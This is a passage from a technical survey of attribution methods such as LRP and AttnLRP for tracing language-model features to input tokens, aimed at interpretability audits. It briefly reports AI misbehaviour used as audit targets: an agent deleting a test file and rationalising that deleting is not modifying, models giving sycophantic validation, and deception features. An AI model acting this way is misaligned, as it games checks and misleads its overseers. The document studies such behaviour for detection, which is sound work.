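| Value-only LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the change in the output. AttnLRP's lead is clearly larger than the reported uncertainties, which are about 0.05 for film reviews and 0.15 for Wikipedia. Gradient × input barely beat random scores, which fits the earlier analysis of how normalisation cancels it.

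AttnLRP scored 45% higher than value-only LRP on film reviews and 39% higher on Wikipedia. Replacing only the attention rules raised the score by about a fifth, so only about half of the improvement comes from how the two methods treat attention, and the rest must come from their rules for other parts of the model. The value-only baseline in the table is therefore weaker than the version ADAG uses, which includes the half rule for gated MLPs.

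In a second test, Achtibat and colleagues used the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, which marks where the answer is in each text. With Mixtral 8x7B, the highest-scoring token was in the marked answer for 96% of questions under AttnLRP and 50% under value-only LRP. They attribute this gap to the additional nonlinear operations in Mixtral's expert layers, where a router chooses among several MLPs for each token. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.

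AttnLRP did not score highest on every measure. On Mixtral, AtMan's positive scores overlapped better with the marked answer than AttnLRP's did (0.83 against 0.72). Both measures are based on the assumption that the model relies only on the answer itself, which the researchers acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

These results are useful for internal features because a feature trace applies the same rules to the layers below the feature. A trace from a middle layer passes through fewer layers, so the rules have fewer places to introduce errors, and its scores might be more faithful than scores for an output. The studies described here did not test this. The near-random result for gradient × input is also a reason to distrust feature traces that use an ordinary backward pass in a model like Llama.

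### Subject–verb agreement

Arras and colleagues used a task in which grammar indicates which words are relevant. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject "keys" requires a plural verb. They took 29,000 examples from natural text and explained the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, using only examples the model got right. This difference, the starting value for the attribution, has the same form as a contrast between two features, $(v_1 - v_2) \cdot h_t$, but is taken at the model's final layer.

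The table gives the share of examples in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Gradient size | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Value-only LRP | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
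| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |

ALTI-Logit splits the output score into contributions from each layer and traces the attention contributions back to tokens. It treats attention weights as fixed, as value-only LRP does, but leaves each MLP's contribution at the position where the MLP produced it. If a feature's value comes largely from MLPs, much of the credit would therefore stay at the feature's own position.

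AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, where value-only LRP also beat AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the difference. AttnLRP's different rule for products may be a factor, since Llama's gated MLPs contain products that GPT-2 lacks. The advantage on Llama could then come partly from the MLPs rather than from attention. This can't be the full explanation, because AttnLRP also beat value-only LRP on BERT, which has no gated MLPs.

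The BERT result also contrasts with leave-one-out tests by You and colleagues, where value-only LRP did better on short film reviews. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a researcher can't choose an LRP variant based on the model's architecture alone.

The subject can rank high without receiving most of the relevance. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP assigned the subject 39% of the positive relevance, compared with 13% for random scores. The remaining 61% went to other tokens, some of which may have influenced the verb. The top few tokens in a heatmap are therefore more reliable than the exact shares.

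Arras and colleagues also tested the assumption that tokens in the subject should have positive scores and all others zero or negative scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP's scores fit this assumption for 38% of tokens, compared with 50% for random scores. The researchers conclude that the assumption is wrong, since words outside the subject can also support the correct verb form.

Mistakes in the reference answers can also have a large effect on the scores. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. With those labels, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small (1 if a subject token ranks first, ½ if second, and so on) was about 0.60. Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with the correct subjects.

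The study suggests that, for internal features, LRP can find an earlier word that determines a property at a later position. But the test sentences are short, and the evidence is usually a single noun. It does not include features for broader concepts, such as deception, whose evidence may be spread over several passages.

### Predicting the effects of patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching (RelP) with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching from ordinary gradients. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured effects on their 100 pairs of prompts with swapped names. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

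| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
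| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP did better in every comparison except for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The improvement is large and consistent in the residual stream. Those results matter most for tracing features to tokens, because the token embeddings are the first state of the residual stream.

The weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. The correlation is 0.55 to 0.62, so a linear fit to RelP's estimates accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variance in the measured effects. Size may be the reason, since Qwen2-0.5B did much better, but one model is too few to establish a trend. Such a trend would matter because the models that auditors most need to examine are far larger.

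In these experiments, RelP used LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gated MLPs, but it used no special rule for attention and applied ordinary gradients to the attention weights. The results therefore support those rules but don't help choose between value-only LRP and AttnLRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a better treatment of attention could improve the results further.

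The metric was the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so the study did not test how well RelP predicts changes in a feature's value.

### Circuits built from LRP scores

Another way to judge attribution scores is to keep only the components with the highest scores and see whether the model still works. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. If $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ its performance when everything outside the circuit $C$ is set to its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ its performance when every component is set to its average, then the circuit's faithfulness is

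$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's performance. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit and should be close to zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits of SAE latents in Pythia-70M for subject–verb agreement. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and about 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance. However, the evaluation left out the first third of each circuit, following earlier work. Components in early layers often respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences may not contain the same words. The evaluation therefore didn't test the part of each circuit that connects the latents to the input tokens.

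*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the ADAG team, applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers replaced integrated gradients with a version of RelP that treats attention weights as constants, and used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved on integrated gradients in almost all settings, including when the researchers used only the original sentences, with zero as the baseline. That setting is closer to an audit, where a matching counterfactual prompt often isn't available.

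RelP slightly improved the circuits of SAE latents trained on MLP outputs, but not those of latents trained on the residual stream. This exception matters because many of the features that researchers want to trace come from residual-stream SAEs. But it concerns how well RelP estimates the latents' effects on the output, and doesn't show that tracing them back to the input would fail.

The experiment most relevant to tracing features scored the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues started a backward pass at one neuron, measured the relevance that reached an earlier one, and weighted that relevance by the later neuron's contribution to the output. Using the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they kept only the strongest connections and measured faithfulness again. RelP reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections and did better than integrated gradients.

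Of the language-model studies, this experiment comes closest to validating LRP from an internal starting value. But its best version blocked relevance from passing through the MLPs in between, so it measured only direct effects, while a trace to input tokens has to pass through those MLPs. Letting relevance through them made the circuits worse, perhaps because removing a connection tests only its direct effect. The experiment also measured performance on the verb, not the activation of the neuron where the pass started.

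A case study examined the model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing found 257 neurons with high scores, and the researchers manually sorted 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling the neurons' activations changed the top prediction for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group led the model to name capitals of other states. As with the Phi-1.5 neurons, these interventions don't test the neurons' link to the input.

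### Choosing attention heads with AttnLRP

*Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores that AttnLRP gives to attention weights. Value-only LRP always sets these scores to zero. A function vector is an activation that represents a task, such as finding an antonym. Researchers extract it from attention heads while the model follows an instruction, then insert it while the model processes a prompt without the instruction to see whether the model performs the task.

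To choose the heads, they marked the essential words of each instruction, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". Starting from the score for the correct answer, they added up the positive relevance of each head's attention from the last position $t$ to these words:

$$\rho_h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R_{a_{t,j}^h},\, 0\right)$$

where $J$ is the set of marked positions. The standard alternative patches each head separately into prompts without a useful instruction and measures the increase in the correct answer's probability.

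The researchers selected the top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, once with AttnLRP and once with patching. When they used the same heads for every task, the AttnLRP heads gave higher accuracy in all three models, by up to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching did about as well when they selected heads separately for each task. Selecting heads with AttnLRP was about 500 times faster on average than with patching.

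AttnLRP used the marked words and patching did not, so the comparison was uneven. Some of AttnLRP's higher accuracy may come from the marking, because knowing that "country" defines the task narrows the search for heads that carry the instruction. The two methods also chose mostly different heads, which suggests that several sets of heads can carry out the same task. AttnLRP's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it found the only heads involved.

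For feature tracing, the result is evidence that AttnLRP's relevance for attention weights contains useful information, despite the problems with its softmax rule. The experiment didn't test the token scores, because the researchers chose the important words themselves. A test of those scores for features would use AttnLRP to choose the words and then replace them.

### Results in long contexts

The main evidence against token attribution comes from tests in which Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) hid a password in long prompts. At 10,000 tokens, the existing methods in their main tables assigned over 90% of the credit to irrelevant text. The table gives the hit ratios (the share of credit assigned to relevant parts of the prompt) for Mistral-7B, with multiples of the equal-score baseline in brackets.

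| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 10.2% (1.4×) | 1.2% (1.6×) |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% (1.9×) | 1.8% (2.5×) |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% (2.2×) | 3.7% (5.2×) |
| TDD | 13.3% (1.8×) | 4.4% (6.1×) |
| AtMan | 20.2% (2.8×) | 3.1% (4.3×) |
| AT2 | 20.4% (2.8×) | 5.6% (7.8×) |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% (6.3×) | 15.4% (21.4×) |

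TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, TDD uses the model's predicted token distributions, and AT2 fits a linear model to attention weights. The last method, Zhang and colleagues' own, adds a learned number for each token to the attention logits in every head and layer. These numbers are trained to make the answer more probable.

The main comparisons don't include LRP. Zhang and colleagues mention it among methods that may accumulate errors over many layers, but they don't report a hit ratio for it. The result for gradient × input is not a reliable substitute, because the two methods performed so differently on Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. The 90% figure therefore doesn't establish how well LRP works in long prompts, and neither do the studies that favour LRP, which mostly used sentences, film reviews and short passages.

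Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the equal-score baseline fell by a factor of ten, while AT2's hit ratio fell by less than a factor of four. AT2's scores therefore became more concentrated on the relevant text compared with an equal split. The same holds for every method in the table, but not for every model. On Llama 2-7B with 4,000 tokens, gradient × input did slightly worse than equal scores (1.7% against 1.9%).

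Thousands of irrelevant tokens with small scores can together receive most of the credit, even if the password has the highest score. A second experiment suggests that the rankings were better than the hit ratios imply. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. As the share of removed tokens rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.3% with gradient × input and from 59.0% to 45.5% with the equal-score baseline.

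The methods differed much more when only 5% of the tokens were left. Accuracy was 9.8% with gradient × input, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with attention bias optimisation. A ranking can therefore be good enough to discard obviously irrelevant text but still fail to isolate the few tokens that matter.

In the example heatmap, AT2 highlighted common function words and punctuation in the irrelevant essay. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that influence the answer. LRP could have a similar problem with commas and the start token.

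These results are a reason not to add up scores over whole passages of a long agent transcript without a test. LRP might assign a little of a deception feature's relevance to each of 9,000 harmless tokens, and their total could exceed the relevance of the instruction that activated the feature. A planted-evidence test that measured both the instruction's rank and its share of the relevance would show whether LRP has this problem.

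### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

OpenAI's comparison of SAE latents concerns their effect on what the model writes, rather than their connection to input tokens. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) wanted to find the latents that cause unwanted behaviour. They had about two million latents, too many to test each by intervention.

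They scored latent $i$ at prompt position $t$ with an ordinary gradient, not with LRP:

$$A_{i,t} = -\left(\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} \cdot d_i\right)\left((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for a given completion, which is lower when the completion is more probable, and $\bar{h}$ is an average activation. The first factor measures how much moving along the latent's decoder vector would raise the completion's probability. The second is a mean-centred dot-product score with that vector. A latent gets a high score only if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the completion more probable.

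The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the average for a good completion from the average for a bad one. Their first case used 35 such pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes inappropriately validated a user's beliefs. In both cases, they compared the top 100 latents by this score with the top 100 by difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

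The researchers tested each latent by adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote new completions. GPT-5 graded the results in the first case study. In both case studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Attribution ranked the same latent first in both, one associated with provocative and extreme language. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

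Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this outcome isn't surprising, because attribution, unlike a difference in activation, estimates an effect on the output. The result agrees with the earlier example from Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the most active latents were often not the most influential. An auditor can use a ranking by attribution to narrow two million latents down to a few worth tracing back to the prompt.

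The experiment does not show what activated the provocative latent. Averaging over the prompt discards the scores of individual positions, and even those scores would show only where the latent had its effect, not which earlier tokens activated it.

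## Costs, practical limits and when to use each method

An auditor can trace many more features with dot-product attribution than with LRP for the same amount of computation, because a thousand features take hardly more computation than one with dot products, while LRP needs a separate backward pass for each feature.

### Counting the passes

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass over the text, up to the layer where the researcher reads the feature. As an example, we use a prompt of $T = 2{,}000$ tokens and a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries.

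Dot-product attribution needs one forward pass and $K \times T$ dot products for $K$ features and $T$ tokens. The dot products take about 8 million multiplications for one feature and 8 billion for 1,000. A full forward pass takes about 16 trillion, so 1,000 features add about 0.05%. The model already computes the activations during generation, so a developer can take the dot products then and store only the scores.

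LRP needs a forward pass and then one backward pass for each starting value. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass if the researcher switches off the gradients for the model's weights, which are needed only for training. A backward pass that starts from the sum of several features returns only the sum of their scores, so getting each feature's scores takes a separate pass. Tracing the same feature from a second position also takes another pass.

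Leave-one-out needs one run per token plus the original run, but each run gives the values of all features at all positions. In a causal model, removing a token cannot affect earlier positions, so the researcher can reuse the keys and values stored for those positions, which roughly halves the computation.

| Method | Passes for $K = 1$ | Passes for $K = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 1 |
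| LRP | 2 | 1,001 |
| LRP with gradient checkpointing | 3 | 2,001 |
| Leave-one-out | 2,001 | 2,001 |
| Leave-one-out with reuse of earlier positions | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Leave-one-out takes hundreds of times as much compute as LRP to trace one feature. For 1,000 features, LRP has no clear advantage, and leave-one-out measures the effects directly. However, averaging over ten substitute words per token makes leave-one-out take ten times as much compute.

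LRP also needs more memory, because the backward pass uses activations from every layer. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of these activations and recomputes the rest, which adds a forward pass for each backward pass in the table. Achtibat and colleagues state that memory then grows with the logarithm of the number of layers, while LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* gives the square root. The square root is consistent with recomputing the activations once, whereas logarithmic growth requires more recomputation.

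Perturbation methods avoid this storage. In an image-explanation test, *AtMan* (2023) used about as much memory as a plain forward pass but took roughly ten times as long as the gradient-based method it was compared with. The gradient-based method needed more than 80 GB for a model with 34 billion parameters.

### Access and architecture

LRP requires the model's weights and software that can run a backward pass, while leave-one-out requires only a way to submit changed texts and read the feature's value. A developer could therefore let an outside auditor run leave-one-out without handing over the weights. LRP can be run after generation, since the finished transcript can go through the model again in one forward pass. Whoever runs it should check that the feature has the same value in this second run as it did during generation.

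Each new architecture may need new propagation rules. In a mixture-of-experts layer like Mixtral's, the output is a weighted sum over the MLPs, or experts, that the router selects for a token:

$$m = \sum_{e \in \text{selected}} g_e(\hat{x})\, F_e(\hat{x})$$

where $F_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is its weight. AttnLRP can apply the half rule to each product and the softmax rule to the router. But the selection itself is all or nothing, so these rules give a token no credit for changing which experts run. Removing that token could then change the feature far more than its score suggests.

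Residual connections can also differ from Llama's plain addition, since some architectures keep several parallel streams and mix them. The ε-rule still applies if the mixing weights are fixed. If the weights depend on the input, the mixing is a product of two activations, and the researcher has to decide how to divide the relevance between them.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of writing them for each architecture. Their 47 rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. On question answering, the highest-scoring token was in the marked answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. They describe the method as practical for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

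High coverage means the software can process a model, but the rules may still not suit it. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias give an example rule that splits relevance by absolute size. Bach and colleagues used this kind of split as a counterexample because it can give positive credit to an input that lowered the value.

### Libraries, attention kernels and precision

The LXT library supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, though its developers warn that attribution for Qwen 3 is skewed towards the first token. LXT replaces parts of the model code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so updates to that library can break it. Its Mixtral example uses an older implementation that the developers no longer maintain, and needs about 30 GB of memory with 4-bit weights, according to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*. The licence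 also matters for companies, because the developers describe LRP as patented and free of charge only for personal and scientific use.

Fused attention kernels compute a head's output without storing the full matrix of attention weights. This makes it impossible to insert a `stop` or `half` around the softmax, but the same changes work outside the kernel:

```
# Value-only LRP
O = fused_attention(stop(Q), stop(K), V)

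# AttnLRP
O = half( fused_attention(half(Q), half(K), V) )
```

Halving the gradient of the query–key product has the same effect as halving the gradients of the queries and keys separately. Either way, the attention kernel needs a backward pass, which some kernels built for fast text generation lack. Methods that read the attention weights, such as the source-position split, must keep them in memory or recompute them. For 2,000 tokens, the 32 layers and 32 heads of Llama 3.1 8B produce about 4 billion attention weights, or 8 GB at 16 bits each.

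Low precision matters most when large contributions cancel. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. Rounding can therefore shift contributions of about 120 and −118 by up to 0.25 each, when their sum is only about 2. The sample code in LXT's *Quickstart* converts the products of embeddings and gradients to 32 bits before adding them. Converting the embeddings and gradients before multiplying them is safer, but it cannot undo rounding from earlier in the backward pass. Repeating a few short traces entirely in 32 bits shows how large the rounding error is.

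### Common errors in reading the scores

A peak in a dot-product heatmap shows where a feature is strongest but doesn't show what caused it. Peaks in an LRP heatmap can mislead too, because some parts of a model receive credit whatever the text. *Every Component Is a Lookup* found that components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even those that didn't contain the task. This became clear only in a comparison with matched prompts, where the credit of components known to matter for the task fell sharply while the first layer's stayed the same. For token scores, a neutral prompt in the same format can show whether the start token or a formatting marker always scores highly.

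The starting value can also contain such a constant. GPT-2's raw scores for next tokens are often around −100, and adding the same number to every token's score would not change its predictions. LRP still divides the whole −100 among the input tokens. *Lookup* reports that AttnLRP scored 6% on its faithfulness test when started from the raw score, where chance is about 50%. Subtracting the average score over the vocabulary avoided the problem. A feature with a large negative value in every text could cause the same error, and a contrast or baseline would also fix that.

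Scores from prompts of different lengths are hard to compare. If a feature has a value of 2, an equal split gives each token 0.02 in a 100-token prompt and 0.001 in a 2,000-token prompt. A score of 0.02 is average in the shorter prompt but twenty times the average in the longer one. Colours are even harder to compare if the software scales them separately for each text, as LXT's sample code does.

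Dropping negative scores can hide the most informative word. In one of LXT's examples, a BERT classifier wrongly accepts a sentence containing "they has". The trace from the "acceptable" score gives "has" a negative score, which suggests that the model detected the error but gave it too little weight. A heatmap of only positive scores would leave "has" uncolored. In an audit, the same omission could hide an instruction to be honest that weakened a deception feature without switching it off.

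Attribution scores estimate a component's effect rather than measure it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that when researchers remove one component of a model, others often compensate, so linear attribution overstates the effect of removal. The paper therefore combines attribution with activation patching.

### Two alternatives

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

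$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} s_t\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With enough steps, the scores add up to approximately $s_t(x) - s_t(x')$, so a large gap between their sum and this difference shows that the researcher used too few. With 50 steps, one feature takes about 100 passes and 1,000 features take about 50,000. The method needs no special propagation rules, and its scores reflect a token's effect on where the model attends as well as the content the token supplies.

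*Every Component Is a Lookup* treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, a sum of stored or copied values with weights that depend on the input. Its method, UNPACK, holds those weights constant and passes credit backwards without gradients. At an attention head, each source position gets credit in proportion to what it contributed along the direction being traced. UNPACK then splits that credit equally among the key, value and query. The key and value shares stay at the source position, and the query share goes to the position that attends to it.

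In the toy model with "river" and "bank", and with zero embeddings as the baseline, the two methods give:

| | river | bank | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| UNPACK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Shapley values | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Effect of removal | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Integrated gradients comes closest to the Shapley values here, ahead of both variants of LRP. It did much worse in the large models tested by Achtibat and colleagues. On question answering, its highest-scoring token was in the marked answer for 68% of questions with Mixtral but only 10% with Flan-T5-XL, where gradient × input reached 60%. One possible reason is that its path runs through blends of embeddings that did not occur in training.

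UNPACK's equal division gives "bank" credit exactly equal to the effect of removing it, but only by coincidence. If both attention logits in the toy model were 1.10, the head would attend equally to both positions with or without the query, so "bank" would have no steering effect. UNPACK would still give the query a third of the head's credit, while AttnLRP would correctly give it zero.

The published results are encouraging but cover narrow tasks. In Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK's scores for connections between components had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the effects of cutting those connections. In a GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between two names, UNPACK found the expected heads in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. In the Pythia models with 410 million or more parameters, the correct name was the highest-scoring token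 on every prompt. According to the paper, simple copying would also direct credit to that name, so this last result provides little evidence about the rest of the circuit.

UNPACK also passed the same perturbation test as AttnLRP and value-only LRP on GPT-2 small, using sentences of at most 45 tokens. Like LRP, it can trace an internal component, and several traces can share one forward pass. But the number of scores it computes grows with the square of the number of layers, and the researchers expect it to need further optimisation for models above 10 billion parameters. LRP is more practical for tracing a single feature in a large model.

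### A worked audit

Suppose an agent deletes a test file, as in the earlier example from Anthropic's system card, and an auditor has the model's weights and a 2,000-token transcript. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

The auditor first runs the transcript through the model and takes dot products with 1,000 features. A feature for rule-breaking has its highest value, 6.0, at the deletion command.

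Next, the auditor traces the value back with both variants of LRP and adds up the token scores within each of four passages. Three are plausible causes, and the fourth, an unrelated instruction of similar length, is a control. The auditor then rewrites each passage in five neutral wordings, keeps the rest of the transcript fixed, and measures the average drop in the feature's value at the same command.

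| Passage | Value-only LRP | AttnLRP | Drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on changing the tests | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Promise of a reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The model's remark that deleting is not modifying | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Unrelated instruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The promise of a reward scores close to zero under value-only LRP, but rewriting it lowers the feature's activation by 0.9. The promise may affect the feature mainly by directing attention to other passages, which would explain why AttnLRP assigns it more relevance.

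Rewriting the ban and the remark together lowers the feature by 4.1. Rewriting each alone lowers it by 1.5 and 1.2, a total of only 2.7, so the two passages are partly redundant. All five tests take 25 forward passes, compared with about 2,000 for leave-one-out on every token.

The model wrote the remark itself, perhaps in response to the ban, so the ban may also have influenced the feature indirectly, through the remark. To include that influence, the auditor removes the ban and has the model write several new continuations. If the model then stops deleting the file, there may be no matching position at which to measure the feature, so the auditor should also compare the model's behaviour with and without the ban.

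Not every audit needs all three steps:

- **Dot products** are unnecessary if the feature and position are already known, for example when a probe applies only to the last token of the prompt.
- **LRP** is unnecessary if there are few candidates to test. With a 50-token prompt or a system prompt of a dozen sentences, the auditor can simply remove each token or rewrite each sentence. Leave-one-out may also be the better choice when the number of features approaches the number of tokens, or when no reliable LRP implementation exists for the model.
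- **Removal or rewriting** is unnecessary if the auditor only wants to monitor where a feature is active or choose transcripts for closer reading. A claim that a particular passage activated the feature needs this test.
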